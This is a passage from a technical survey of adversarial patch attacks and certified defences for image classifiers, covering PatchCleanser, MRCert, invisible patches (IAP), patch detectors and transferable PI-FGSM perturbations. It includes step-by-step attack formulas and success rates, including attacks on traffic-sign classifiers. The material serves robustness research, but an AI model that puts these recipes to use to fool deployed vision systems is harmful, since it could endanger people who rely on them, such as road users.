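The certificate also doesn't tell a user whether to trust the label of a new photograph, since the check needs a clean image and the true label. The classifier's own answer could replace the true label, but Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) show in *MRCert* that the check then can't succeed if a patch has already changed the label of a certified image. The mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the classifier's answer for the unmasked image.

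Their own method, MRCert, combines up to four masks and treats clean and patched inputs differently. In a test on ImageNet with real attacks using 16 × 16 patches, it returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1% of the images that the undefended classifier got wrong. The older kind of certificate covered none of them. This guarantee, too, assumes that the patch is no larger than the defender expected.

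### Certified accuracy on photographs and traffic signs

In 2021, Xiang and colleagues used their PatchCleanser defence to certify 62.1% of ImageNet test images against a patch covering 2% of the image. Their vision transformer classified 83.9% of clean images correctly with the defence and 84.8% without it. Earlier certified defences classified only about 55% of clean images correctly, largely because they needed small receptive fields. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, so it avoids this loss, but it is slow. It took about 0.67 seconds per image with 36 masks, and 0.08 seconds in its fastest setting, which certified only 44.3% of images.

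Zhou and colleagues compared MRCert with *PatchCURE* (2023), a successor to PatchCleanser that can apply the masks to features inside the network as well as to the image. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), Saxena, Verma and colleagues used PatchCleanser on German road signs.

| Defence and test, 2026 | Patch size | Accuracy on clean images | Certified accuracy |
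|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.6% | 63.5% |
| PatchCURE, ImageNet | 2% | 81.4% | 53.4% |
| MRCert, ImageNet | 0.5% | 81.3% | 57.8% |
| MRCert, ImageNet | 2% | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| PatchCleanser, road signs, ordinary training | 2.4% | 96.1% | 4.8% |
| PatchCleanser, road signs, training with masks | 2.4% | 93.7% | 60.0% |

The road signs show how much the guarantee depends on the classifier. The ordinary ResNet-50 was very accurate on clean signs, but PatchCleanser certified hardly any of them. A mask over the centre of a sign can hide the only part that distinguishes it from others, such as the digits on signs for 30, 50 and 80. Masks near the edge do little harm. In a smaller network with ordinary training, each of the four central masks alone raised the error to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed-limit images passed the check.

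Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on signs covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, choosing central masks more often. This raised certified accuracy to 60.0% without changing the defence or the proof. When they attacked the signs with actual patches, the defended network classified 85.7% correctly, but they had optimised those patches against the undefended network, so a better attack could lower accuracy further. On these test images, accuracy under the worst possible attack is between 60.0% and 85.7%.

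Lyu and colleagues report a higher figure for their CertMask defence, 75.5% on ImageNet against a 2% patch, but it is less well supported. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover any possible patch. If the predictions disagree, it returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Suppose the six masked copies that hide the patch give the correct label, "dog", one other copy also gives "dog", and the rest give "cat". No label appears exactly six times, so CertMask returns "cat". Their paper proves how many masks cover each position, but not that the vote always returns the right label.

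### When the patch is larger than assumed

PatchCleanser's guarantee does not hold for patches larger than p. With the masks in the example above, a patch 33 pixels wide that starts at pixel 32 ends at pixel 64. It extends one pixel past the end of the first mask and starts one pixel before the second, so each mask leaves a strip one pixel wide visible. That strip may not be enough to change the label, but the proof no longer rules out that it could.

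Larger patches are more dangerous. A patch 65 pixels wide, about 8% of the image, doesn't fit under any of the masks, so every copy in the first round contains part of it. If the classifier gives all 36 copies the same wrong label, PatchCleanser returns that label in its first step without warning, just as it would return a unanimous label for a clean image.

The defender can assume a larger patch from the start, but larger patches need larger masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to classifiers that list several objects in one image, also notes this. Larger masks hide more of the picture, so fewer images pass the check. The table gives the mask widths calculated from the formula and the certified accuracies that Xiang and colleagues measured on ImageNet.

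| Largest patch assumed | Share of the image | Width of each mask | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 2% | 64 | 62.1% |
| 64 × 64 | 8% | 90 | 46.1% |
| 112 × 112 | 25% | 130 | 20.5% |

Overestimating the patch size is therefore safer than underestimating it. A defender who prepares for a 64-pixel patch keeps the 46.1% guarantee if the attacker uses a 32-pixel patch. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 80% even with masks for the largest patch in the table.

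The guarantee depends on the patch's shape as well as its area. A strip 4 pixels high and 125 pixels wide covers 1% of the image, but it is far too long for masks designed for a 1% square. Xiang and colleagues can cover every rectangle of that area by adding masks of six different shapes. In a test on 500 images, this reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8%. Certified accuracy was 45.8% against two 1% patches at once, compared with 63.2% against a single 2% patch.

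The defender also has to convert a physical sticker's real size into pixels. Halving the distance to the camera roughly quadruples the share of the frame the sticker covers, so a patch within the limit at 20 metres may exceed it at 10. A system that first crops the image to the road sign avoids much of this problem, because the sticker's share of the sign stays about the same as the car approaches.

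## Disguised and invisible patches

The toaster sticker is conspicuous, but an attacker may want to disguise or hide a patch. The attacker may try to make it look like an ordinary object, such as a flower or graffiti, so that people who see it don't suspect anything, or blend it into the picture so that people don't notice it. The attacker may also want to get it past software that searches each image for patches before the classifier receives it.

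Papers often call all such patches "inconspicuous" or "stealthy", but a patch can achieve one of these aims without the others. For example, a flower pasted onto a street scene is easy to see. A patch that people spot almost every time can still get past most of the detection software.

### Patches that look like ordinary objects

Brown and colleagues disguised a patch in the same 2017 paper that introduced the toaster sticker. They proposed a limit on how far the patch p may differ from a harmless-looking picture:

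‖p − p_orig‖∞ < ε

Here p_orig is the harmless picture, and every pixel value in the patch must stay within ε of the corresponding value in p_orig. In the experiment, they kept the patch close to a tie-dye pattern by minimising the L2 distance between the two, and cut the patch into the shape of a peace sign.

They found that the disguised patch kept much of its effectiveness but had to be much larger. Karmon and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a disguised patch must cover about 35% of the image to work about 90% of the time, while an undisguised one must cover about 10%. In a 224 × 224 image, 35% is a square of about 133 × 133 pixels.

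The linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used gives a rough explanation, though real networks aren't linear. In that model, moving n values by ε each shifts the score in proportion to ε × n. If the disguise lets the attacker move each value only two sevenths as far, the attacker needs 3.5 times as many values for the same shift. A sticker that fills a third of the picture is also easy to notice, even if the disguise hides its purpose.

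*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2017) describes black and white stickers that resemble the graffiti people are used to seeing on road signs. In tests with the stickers on a real stop sign, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label for all of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the video frames from a moving vehicle. However, the researchers designed the stickers for a particular sign, while an attacker can put a toaster patch in almost any scene.

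Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, imitate damage instead. They train an image generator on clean and weathered traffic signs, then adjust its settings until the cracks, dirt and peeling paint it adds make a classifier misread the sign. The damage can spread over the whole sign, so the attack isn't strictly a patch, but it also relies on people expecting signs to look a little worn.

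Attackers can also make natural-looking patches with a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator learns to turn a list of random numbers into a picture that resembles its training pictures. The attacker adjusts only the numbers, not the trained generator, so each candidate patch should look like, say, a flower. This limits the attacker to pictures that the generator can make.

Pavlitskaya, Codău and Zöllner (2022), in *Feasibility of Inconspicuous GAN-generated Adversarial Patches against Object Detection*, compared realistic GAN-generated patches with ordinary ones. The realistic patches were less effective when they trained the generator and the patch together, but they report about the same performance as ordinary patches with a generator trained beforehand. However, some of these patches grew darker during optimisation, and the tests of patches made for a single image used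 only one photograph. They also describe earlier flower patches for classifiers, called TnT, that succeeded up to three times as often as the patches in *LaVAN*, so a natural look doesn't always weaken an attack.

A much larger comparison did find that natural-looking patches were less effective. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested patches meant to stop object detectors from finding people. Three conspicuous kinds reduced the detectors' average precision on people to between 34 and 44 out of 100, while two natural-looking kinds left it at 71 and 73.

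*Diffusion to Confusion* (2023) introduces one of these natural-looking kinds of patch and tests it in a user study. Participants saw examples of what counted as a natural patch, then rated other patches as natural or unnatural. The new patches' ratings came closest to those of real-world images. But participants judged the patches in isolation, and a picture that looks natural alone may look odd on somebody's chest.

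*BadPatch* (2024) uses a single setting to balance natural appearance against attack strength. The researchers chose a middle value after measuring naturalness with software that compared each patch with GPT-4o's description of a reference picture. This measurement doesn't show whether people would find the patch natural.

### How IAP blends a patch into a picture

In *IAP* (short for "invisible adversarial patch"), Dutta and Zhang try to make a patch that people can't see. They put large changes where people are least likely to notice them, instead of capping the change to each pixel.

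The attack begins by choosing a location. For each possible position of the patch, it adds up the following score over all the pixels that the patch would cover:

G = Σ J / Sens

J measures how much each part of the image supports the correct label. Dutta and Zhang compute it with Grad-CAM. This method takes the feature maps from a late layer of the network, weights each one by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative results to zero.

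Sens estimates how easily a person would notice a change at that pixel:

Sens = 1 / (σ + λ)

Here σ is the smaller of the horizontal and vertical variation between neighbouring pixels, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. People notice changes less easily in busy textures than on smooth surfaces, but changes along edges are easy to see. Using the smaller variation means that a vertical edge, such as the side of a door, counts as smooth because it varies in only one direction.

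Dividing by Sens is the same as multiplying by σ + λ, so a good location has to matter to the network and also have texture. Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a smooth leather coat standing on gravel. Ignoring λ, typical scores per pixel might be:

| Location | Support for "dog" (J) | Texture (σ) | Score (J × σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leather coat | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.045 |
| Fur | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.180 |
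| Gravel | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.020 |

The patch goes on the fur. The coat affects the network's label more, but it is too smooth to hide a change. The gravel hides changes well but hardly affects the label.

The patch starts as an exact copy of the pixels it will replace. The attack then changes it in small steps to minimise

L = w₁ · CE(t) − w₂ · CE(y) + w₃ · D

CE is the usual loss for a given label. The first term raises the probability of the target label t, and the second lowers that of the true label y. D is the visibility penalty, which is Sens times the size of the change, averaged over the patch. With the numbers above, changing a pixel value on the leather coat by 0.1 adds 0.1 / 0.05 = 2 to the sum used for this average, while the same change on the gravel adds 0.25. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set the balance between success and invisibility.

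The last part of the method protects the colours. An ordinary gradient step treats red, green and blue separately, so it might raise the red value of a brown pixel and lower the green, leaving a reddish speck. IAP averages the gradient over the three channels, giving a single number ḡ per pixel, and then updates each value δ of the patch as follows:

δ_new = δ − η · ḡ · δ / Sens = δ · (1 − η · ḡ / Sens)

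Here η is the step size. The formula multiplies all three channels by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. If the factor is 1.1, a brown pixel with values (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) becomes (0.66, 0.44, 0.22), which is a slightly lighter brown. Textured areas have a low Sens, so they change faster. A completely black pixel can never change under this formula, and colours can still shift when a bright pixel reaches the maximum value.

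The patch is hard to see mostly because of this update rule. When Dutta and Zhang replaced it with Adam, a standard optimiser that changes each channel separately, the attack succeeded slightly more often but the patch became much easier to see.

### Success rates and the test with viewers

Dutta and Zhang tested the attack on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, one from each class, with "toaster" as the target. They also tested it on photographs of ten people's faces, using three different people as targets. The patches measured 84 × 84 pixels, or 14% of the image. One of the comparison attacks, MPGD, is ordinary PGD confined to the patch, and it can change each value by at most 16/255.

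| Network | Brown and colleagues' method, ImageNet | MPGD, ImageNet | IAP, ImageNet | IAP, faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.1% | 97.8% | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| VGG16 | 100% | 96.5% | 99.1% | 99.4% |
| Swin-Tiny | 99.8% | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Swin-Base | 97.9% | 70.5% | 99.4% | 98.2% |

These are targeted success rates. At this patch size, hiding the patch cost almost nothing in success.

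Dutta and Zhang tested whether people could see the patches by showing 28 participants 20 pairs of images each. Each pair had one clean image and one attacked image, made with IAP in ten pairs and MPGD in the other ten. Participants could answer that the left image was attacked, the right one was, both were, or neither was. They correctly identified the attacked image in 4.2% of the IAP pairs and 94.5% of the MPGD pairs.

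This is good evidence that the patches are hard to see. All the participants had a background in machine learning, 82% knew about adversarial examples, and they could compare the two images directly. But someone who saw a faint difference and wasn't sure could still answer "both clean". Making participants choose between left and right would have been a stricter test, because a result clearly above 50% would show that they could see something. The obvious MPGD patches may also have led participants to expect all attacks to be that obvious.

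The result for MPGD is striking because its changes were limited to 16/255. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, viewers flagged only 42% of images with noise at that limit over the whole picture. Those viewers saw one image at a time, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the gap fits what Sen and colleagues suspected, that a sharp border makes a change easier to notice.

### Where the network's attention goes

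Brown and colleagues thought that patches work by being extremely salient to the network, and some defences therefore look for the patch where the network's attention is strongest. Dutta and Zhang used Grad-CAM to check whether such defences would find their patches. The point of strongest attention lay outside the patch in about 70% of attacked images on average, ranging from 53.7% for ResNet-50 to 81.3% for Swin-Base.

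A randomly chosen point would fall outside a patch of this size 86% of the time, so the strongest attention was inside the patch about twice as often as chance would predict. The attack places patches in areas that already matter to the network, so this doesn't mean the patch attracted the attention. A better test would count how often the strongest point moved into the patch after the attack. Dutta and Zhang show examples in which it didn't, but the 70% figure doesn't measure how often it moved.

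Like the repair test by Karmon and colleagues, Grad-CAM uses gradients, so it can't show that the network ignores the patch. But both results suggest that defenders can't rely on gradient-based methods to find a patch.

### Detectors that look for unusual patches

Other defences examine the image itself. Optimisation usually produces patches with bright colours and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which are less common in ordinary photographs. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, divided images into small blocks and suppressed the pixels in blocks with unusually abrupt changes. *LaVAN* patches covering 2% of the image reduced Inception v3's accuracy from 75.6% to 11.0%, and this defence restored it to 70.9%. The defence also lowered accuracy on clean images from 75.6% to 71.1%.

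Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2026), in *PatchBlock*, use a different statistic, called mutual information. It measures how much the pixel values X in one part of an image reveal about the values Y in another:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) · log [ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ]

If the two parts are unrelated, p(x, y) equals p(x) · p(y) and the result is zero. The researchers found that areas containing a conspicuous patch have abnormally high values. Their defence works in three steps:

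1. It cuts the image into windows about 50 pixels wide and compares each window with its neighbours.
2. It looks for outliers with an isolation forest, a method that repeatedly splits the windows into groups. A window that ends up alone after only a few splits is unusual.
3. It simplifies the most unusual windows, keeping 85% to 90% of their information, which removes much of the patch's effect.

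The filter raised a vision transformer's accuracy against the patch of Brown and colleagues from 0% to 77.9%, close to its 83.9% on clean images. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.7%, compared with 79.5% on clean images. The filter took about 0.07 seconds per image on a laptop. However, the tests used only well-known, conspicuous patches, so they don't show how well the defence would work against a hidden one.

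All such detectors rely on patches having different statistics from ordinary image areas. If the difference is large, a threshold catches nearly every patch and flags few clean areas. As a patch becomes less conspicuous, its statistics move closer to those of fur, leaves or printed fabric. The defender then has to miss more patches or alter more clean areas, which lowers accuracy on clean images. *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) therefore combines a detector for strong patterns with adversarial training, which is meant to handle the weaker ones.

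Dutta and Zhang tested several attacks against six defences, using ResNet-50 as the classifier. The table shows how often ResNet-50 still gave the target label after each defence had processed the image.

| Defence | Brown and colleagues' method | MPGD | IAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jedi | 46.8% | 68.2% | 78.6% |
| Jujutsu | 0.0% | 95.1% | 99.8% |
| SAC | 2.7% | 11.6% | 100% |
| DW | 1.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |
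| DIFFender | 35.5% | 95.7% | 99.8% |
| DiffPAD | 33.2% | 92.1% | 98.6% |

It matters to separate what people notice from what software stops. Participants spotted the patches in the MPGD column almost every time, but SAC was the only defense that stopped most of them.

Natural-looking patches also escape some patch detectors. Zheng and colleagues measured how much the area a defence marks overlaps with the real patch, where 100% is a perfect match. For NAPGuard, a detector designed with natural-looking patches in mind, the overlap was 49% to 77% for three conspicuous kinds of patch but only 11% and 35% for two natural-looking kinds. However, the natural-looking patches were weaker attacks to begin with, and escaping detection didn't make them more harmful overall than the conspicuous ones. With NAPGuard in place, average precision on people was 68 to 79 under the conspicuous patches, and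 74 and 81 under the natural-looking ones.

Zheng and colleagues argue that defences miss natural-looking patches because these differ from the patches the defences learned to recognise. Researchers had often assumed that natural-looking patches escape detection because they contain less fine, abrupt detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between natural-looking patches and others. Retraining NAPGuard on a more varied collection supported their explanation, raising average precision under the patches from *Diffusion to Confusion* from 71.4 to 85.7.

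Retraining also helped against two kinds of patch left out of the training collection, but some defences improved more than others. Against one of these kinds, average precision rose from 4.2 to 71.3 with SAC, but only from 18.3 to 22.4 with Adyolo. Kumar and Agarwal found that, among simpler patch detectors, those using features from VGG16 worked best on patches seen in training, but those using features from a vision transformer worked better on new ones. A detector's score on familiar patches is therefore a poor guide to how well it will detect new ones.

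### What an attacker gives up by hiding

The main drawback of an invisible patch for an attacker is that it is hard to reuse. *IAP* builds each patch from the pixels it replaces, so a patch made for a dog's fur would show up as a square of fur on a car. The attacker therefore needs the exact image in advance and has to repeat the optimisation for every image, which took about 19 seconds per image for Swin-Base. The main attack also needs the model's parameters. Dutta and Zhang made a black-box version that used another network to choose the location and a starting pattern, then refined the pattern with up to 12,000 queries. It caused errors in 89% to 97% of images, but the attacker could not choose which label the model gave.

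Physical use is harder still. The main tests used digital images, where the attacker can set every pixel exactly. For printed patches, Dutta and Zhang started from a picture of a sticker instead of the scene's own pixels. The printed patches caused errors in 70% of cases on average, in a small test with five photographs of each of five kinds of object. This version was also untargeted, and the 4.2% detection rate doesn't apply to it, because the participants had judged digital patches.

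Attackers who disguise a patch as an object can still print it and, in many cases, reuse it. The disguise usually weakens the attack, and attackers may have to make the patch larger to compensate, as with the peace sign.

Another reason invisible patches need a large area is that the attacker can then spread the change more thinly. On Swin-Base, IAP succeeded 99.4% of the time with patches covering 14% of the image but only 72.2% with patches covering 2%, and the smaller patches were easier to see. A larger patch may also exceed the size that a certified masking defence was built for.

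## Patch-wise perturbations and transfer to unseen models

A patch-wise perturbation is faint noise over the whole image, so a masking defence such as PatchCleanser can't remove it. The name refers to small clusters of neighbouring pixels that the attack pushes in the same direction. The clusters are meant to help the attack transfer to unseen networks, where ordinary faint noise and localised patches both lose much of their effect.

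### Why extra steps can hurt transfer

Wang and colleagues attribute the poor transfer of iterated FGSM to overfitting. Two networks trained on the same photographs share some weaknesses, but each also has weaknesses of its own. The attack uses only the surrogate's loss, so it exploits both kinds equally. Once the surrogate has changed its label, further steps keep raising the surrogate's loss, whether or not they affect other networks.

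By 2020, researchers had three common ways to reduce this overfitting:

- **Momentum** adds up the gradients from earlier steps, with g = μ · g + ∇J / ‖∇J‖₁, and moves each pixel along the sign of g. A direction that appears in only one step then has little influence.
- **Input diversity** randomly resizes and pads the image before computing each gradient, so the noise has to work on many slightly different views.
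- **Translation-invariant attacks**, from *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019), blur the gradient before taking its sign. This approximates an average over shifted copies of the image, and it also makes neighbouring pixels move together.

### The case for clustered noise

In *Patch-wise Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Network*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2020) aimed mainly to cluster the noise. They started from Grad-CAM heat maps, which showed that different networks relied on different parts of an image, but that these parts were usually connected regions rather than scattered pixels. Networks trained to resist attacks tended to rely on larger regions. Gao and colleagues therefore expected clustered noise to disturb more of the regions an unseen network might use.

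Another reason is that convolutional networks and software that shrinks images both combine neighbouring pixels. If nine neighbouring values each move by 16 in the same direction, their average also moves by 16, but if each moves in a random direction, the average typically moves by only 16 / √9 ≈ 5.3.

### PI-FGSM step by step

Their attack is the patch-wise iterative fast gradient sign method, or PI-FGSM. An ordinary iterated attack with T steps usually moves each value by ε/T per step, so it can never exceed the limit. PI-FGSM multiplies this step by an amplification factor β. Many pixels then try to go past the limit, and the attack passes the excess on to their neighbours. Each step works as follows:

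1. Compute the sign of the loss gradient for every pixel value.
2. Add β · (ε/T) times that sign to a running total a, which may exceed ε.
3. Compute the excess C, which is the part of a beyond the limit: C = max(|a| − ε, 0) · sign(a).
4. For each pixel, average the excess of its neighbours using a small kernel W. The centre of the kernel is zero, so a pixel doesn't receive its own excess.
5. Move the image by the amplified step plus γ times the sign of that average, then clip the result. Add the second push to the running total as well.

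The update is

xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + β · (ε/T) · sign(∇J) + γ · sign(W ∗ C))

where ∗ means sliding the kernel over the image. Take ε = 16, T = 10, β = 10, γ = 16 and a 3 × 3 kernel. The ordinary step would be 1.6, and the amplified step is 16.

Suppose a pixel has the value 120 and the gradient is positive there twice in a row. The first step raises the value to 136 and the running total to 16, so there is no excess yet. The second step raises the total to 32, which leaves an excess of 16. Clipping keeps the pixel at 136, and an ordinary attack would discard the excess.

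Suppose one of its neighbours moved up in the first step and down in the second, which would return it to its original value. If no other pixel around that neighbour has any excess, the average it receives is 16 / 8 = 2. The attack uses only the sign of this average, so it pushes the neighbour up by γ = 16. The other seven neighbours get the same push before clipping, unless excess from elsewhere cancels or outweighs it. Over ten steps, this produces blocks of pixels that have moved in the same direction.

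Gao and colleagues found that the best kernel size depended on the target. A 3 × 3 kernel worked best against ordinary networks, and 7 × 7 worked well against adversarially trained ones. For networks with built-in noise filters, 21 × 21 was slightly better. An attacker who knows nothing about the target wouldn't know which size to choose.

### Results in 2020

Gao and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 images with ε = 16 on the 0 to 255 scale, a level at which people can often see the noise. The table shows untargeted success rates for noise made using Inception-v3. The last target is another Inception-v3, trained partly on adversarial examples made with other networks.

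| Target | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Momentum | PI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 38.0% | 29.6% | 54.1% | 58.6% |
| ResNet-152 | 33.1% | 19.4% | 43.5% | 45.0% |
| DenseNet-161 | 41.4% | 20.7% | 45.8% | 61.7% |
| Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | 16.8% | 11.7% | 21.9% | 39.3% |

PI-FGSM transferred much better than iterated FGSM and still fooled the surrogate every time. But its lead over the momentum attack on ordinary networks came almost entirely from DenseNet-161, which takes smaller images than the others, so the researchers had to shrink the attacked images from 299 to 224 pixels on a side. Across the four surrogates, PI-FGSM beat the momentum attack by an average of about 15 percentage points on DenseNet-161 and by only about 1 point on the other ordinary targets. Gao and colleagues say that clustering reduces the effect of resizing, so the DenseNet result mainly shows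 that clustered noise survives shrinking.

Adding PI-FGSM to other methods also produced smaller gains. Momentum and input diversity together fooled Inception-v4 on 78.9% of images, and adding PI-FGSM raised this to 81.8%. On ResNet-152, adding it lowered the success rate from 63.9% to 63.4%.

Feature-denoising networks, which are adversarially trained and have layers that filter noise from their internal features, were far harder to fool. Gao and colleagues succeeded on only 10.4% to 11.7% of images, even when they built the noise on four ordinary networks at once and combined PI-FGSM with input diversity and the translation-invariant method. PI-FGSM alone succeeded on 6.0% to 8.7%, and iterated FGSM on less than 1%.

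Changing the surrogate helped much more than changing the attack. When the researchers built the noise on one of these robust networks, PI-FGSM fooled the others on about 62% of images and plain iterated FGSM on about 56%. Momentum, input diversity and the translation-invariant method all did worse than plain iterated FGSM here. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) later trained 36 networks to study whether adversarial training makes attacks built on a network transfer better. They argue that developers should also test how well attacks built on a robust model transfer, since publishing such a model may give attackers a better surrogate.

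### Clustering or a fuller budget?

PI-FGSM differs from iterated FGSM in two ways that could each explain its success. It groups the noise, and its larger steps bring more pixels close to the ε limit, so it adds more noise than iterated FGSM under the same limit.

A toy model gives a sense of the difference. Suppose the gradient at a pixel is equally likely to be positive or negative at each of ten steps. With steps of 1.6, the ups and downs mostly cancel. The average distance from zero after ten random steps of length 1 is

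10 × 252 / 1,024 ≈ 2.46

where 252 is the number of ways to have five ups and five downs. Multiplied by 1.6, this gives an average change of about 3.9, a quarter of what the limit allows.

With steps of 16 and clipping, the change to a pixel can only be −16, 0 or +16. A change of zero always becomes −16 or +16 at the next step, while a change of either −16 or +16 is equally likely to stay the same or return to zero. In the long run the change is zero a third of the time, so its average size is two thirds of 16, or about 10.7. Ten steps are enough to come very close to this average.

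| Toy attack, ε = 16 | Average change | Root-mean-square change |
|---|---|---|
| Ten steps of 1.6 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| Ten clipped steps of 16 | 10.7 | 13.1 |

The toy example shows that two attacks with the same cap can differ in L2 size by a factor of about 2.6. Real gradients aren't random, so the exact numbers will be different in practice.

*Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022) reports that transfer depends closely on the L2 size of a perturbation and not on its L∞ size, and that raising the L2 size with L∞ fixed can improve transfer. *Measuring the Transferability of $\ell_\infty$ Attacks by the $\ell_2$ Norm* (2021) concludes that researchers should also hold the L2 size constant. Otherwise an attack can seem to transfer better only because its noise is easier to see.

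Gao and colleagues tested amplification separately. Larger steps improved most attacks but had little effect on the momentum attack, and PI-FGSM still transferred much better than iterated FGSM with amplification alone. They show this comparison only as curves, but their tests of different values of γ give similar evidence in numbers. With γ = 1, excess noise moves the neighbours by only one level per step, so the attack is close to amplification alone, while γ = 16 gives the full method. The table averages the results for noise built on Inception-v3.

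| Attack | Four ordinary networks | Three adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 22.5% | 9.8% |
| FGSM | 36.6% | 13.6% |
| PI-FGSM, γ = 1 | 34.6% | 11.2% |
| PI-FGSM, γ = 16 | 54.9% | 36.5% |

On ordinary networks, larger steps add about 12 points over iterated FGSM, and the pushes to neighbouring pixels add another 20. On adversarially trained networks, the larger steps add almost nothing without the pushes.

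This still doesn't settle the question, because the pushes also use more of the budget. A pixel at +16 that receives both a gradient step and a push from its neighbours would move by +32, 0 or −32. After clipping, it is at +16 or −16, never at zero, so the full method should bring the average change even closer to 16.

FGSM helps to separate the two explanations because it moves every value by exactly 16, except where a value reaches the end of the valid range. No attack with this cap can use more of the budget, but FGSM transfers much less often than the full PI-FGSM, so filling the budget isn't enough to explain PI-FGSM's transfer rate.

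The single-step translation-invariant attack provides an even cleaner comparison because it differs from FGSM only in blurring the gradient first. It also moves every value by 16, so its noise is as large as FGSM's in every norm. On the same three adversarially trained networks, it succeeded 28.0% of the time on average, compared with 13.6% for FGSM. Grouping the noise therefore helps against these defended networks. The evidence for ordinary networks is weaker because Gao and colleagues left this attack out of those tests.

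### Choosing the wrong label

PI-FGSM was originally untargeted. *Patch-wise++ Perturbation for Adversarial Targeted Attacks* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, adapted it to produce a chosen label. A targeted attack has to move the image into the region of one particular class, and large steps can overshoot that region. The group also built the noise on several networks at once by averaging their logits, which creates another problem.

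They give an example with five surrogates and two labels. The target label, "scale", gets logits of 20, 2, 1, 1 and 1, while the true label, "dung beetle", gets 3 from every network. The averages are 5 and 3, so softmax gives "scale" a probability of 0.88, and the loss is already low. But four of the five networks still score "dung beetle" higher, and an unseen network probably would too.

Patch-wise++ divides the averaged logits by a temperature τ before applying softmax. The probability of "scale" falls to about 0.79 with τ = 1.5, the value Gao and colleagues used in their main tests, and to 0.55 with τ = 10. They argue that the resulting higher loss pushes the image further towards the target class.

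That explanation is incomplete, because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient. For a target label t, the gradient of the loss is

∇J = (1/τ) · Σₖ pₖ · (∇zₖ − ∇zₜ)

where zₖ is the average logit of label k and pₖ its softened probability. With only two labels, the sum has a single non-zero term. The temperature changes its length but not its signs, so the attack would take exactly the same step. With 1,000 labels, the temperature can change the direction by giving more weight to labels further down the list. For example, if one wrong label is two points ahead of another, it gets 7.4 times as much weight at τ = 1 but only 3.8 times as much at τ = 1.5. The attack then moves the image away from more rival labels at once.

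The researchers built noise on five ordinary networks and tested it on a sixth, repeating this for each of the six.

| Targeted attack | Average success on the unseen network |
|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 6.4% |
| PI-FGSM | 41.4% |
| PI-FGSM with temperature (Patch-wise++) | 45.9% |
| Patch-wise++ with input diversity and translation invariance | 68.1% |

Most of the improvement came from PI-FGSM itself, and the temperature added 4.5 points. The temperature had no apparent benefit without amplified steps. In an example with a single surrogate, the temperature made that surrogate more confident in the target label but also made some unseen networks more confident in the true label.

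Larger clusters didn't help these targeted attacks. Widening the kernel from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 by about 20 percentage points. A block of noise that shifts neighboring pixels in the same direction may disturb many features at once. That is enough for an untargeted attack, but imitating a particular class probably needs finer detail.

The tests also show why attackers should check each surrogate separately. With iterated FGSM, the five-network average gave the target label 99.4% of the time, but individual surrogates gave it only 80.7%. The gap was smaller with PI-FGSM, 99.3% against 93.9%.

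### Transfer between classifiers in 2026

PI-FGSM is a fairly weak attack by current standards. Wang and colleagues tested over a hundred transfer attacks under one protocol, and built most of them on ResNet-50 with a perturbation limit of 16/255. The table shows untargeted success rates for some of these attacks, with an average over 13 networks and defences, including ResNet-50 itself. Swin is a vision transformer, and DiffPure is a defence that adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model.

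| Attack | Inception-v3 | Swin | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 17.7% | 15.7% | 8.7% | 27.7% |
| Momentum | 37.4% | 28.1% | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| Translation-invariant, with momentum | 38.9% | 19.0% | 32.3% | 38.8% |
| PI-FGSM | 57.9% | 20.6% | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Input diversity, with momentum | 57.1% | 45.3% | 19.9% | 49.6% |
| MEF | 91.4% | 88.3% | 44.3% | 77.5% |
| OPS | 98.7% | 96.3% | 88.9% | 91.2% |

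The two attacks that group neighbouring pixels have the same strengths and weaknesses. Both got past DiffPure two to three times as often as momentum alone, which fits the idea that clustered noise survives smoothing. But both did worse than momentum on three of the four transformers in the benchmark. Gao and colleagues tested only convolutional networks, so their results could not show this weakness.

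MEF and OPS are much stronger because they look for noise that still works when conditions change a little. MEF searches for noise that keeps the loss high even after small changes to the image. OPS computes gradients under many random transformations and small random perturbations. The toaster sticker was made on a similar principle, by averaging over scenes. Both methods need far more computation than PI-FGSM, which computes one gradient per step.

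The averages need careful interpretation. Almost every attack scored around 40% against the adversarially trained network, from iterated FGSM at 39.7% to MEF at 47.6%. The benchmark counts any wrong label as a success, so many of these successes are probably images that the network gets wrong without an attack. OPS reached 60.9%, and DRA, an attack that first fine-tunes the surrogate, reached 70.8%.

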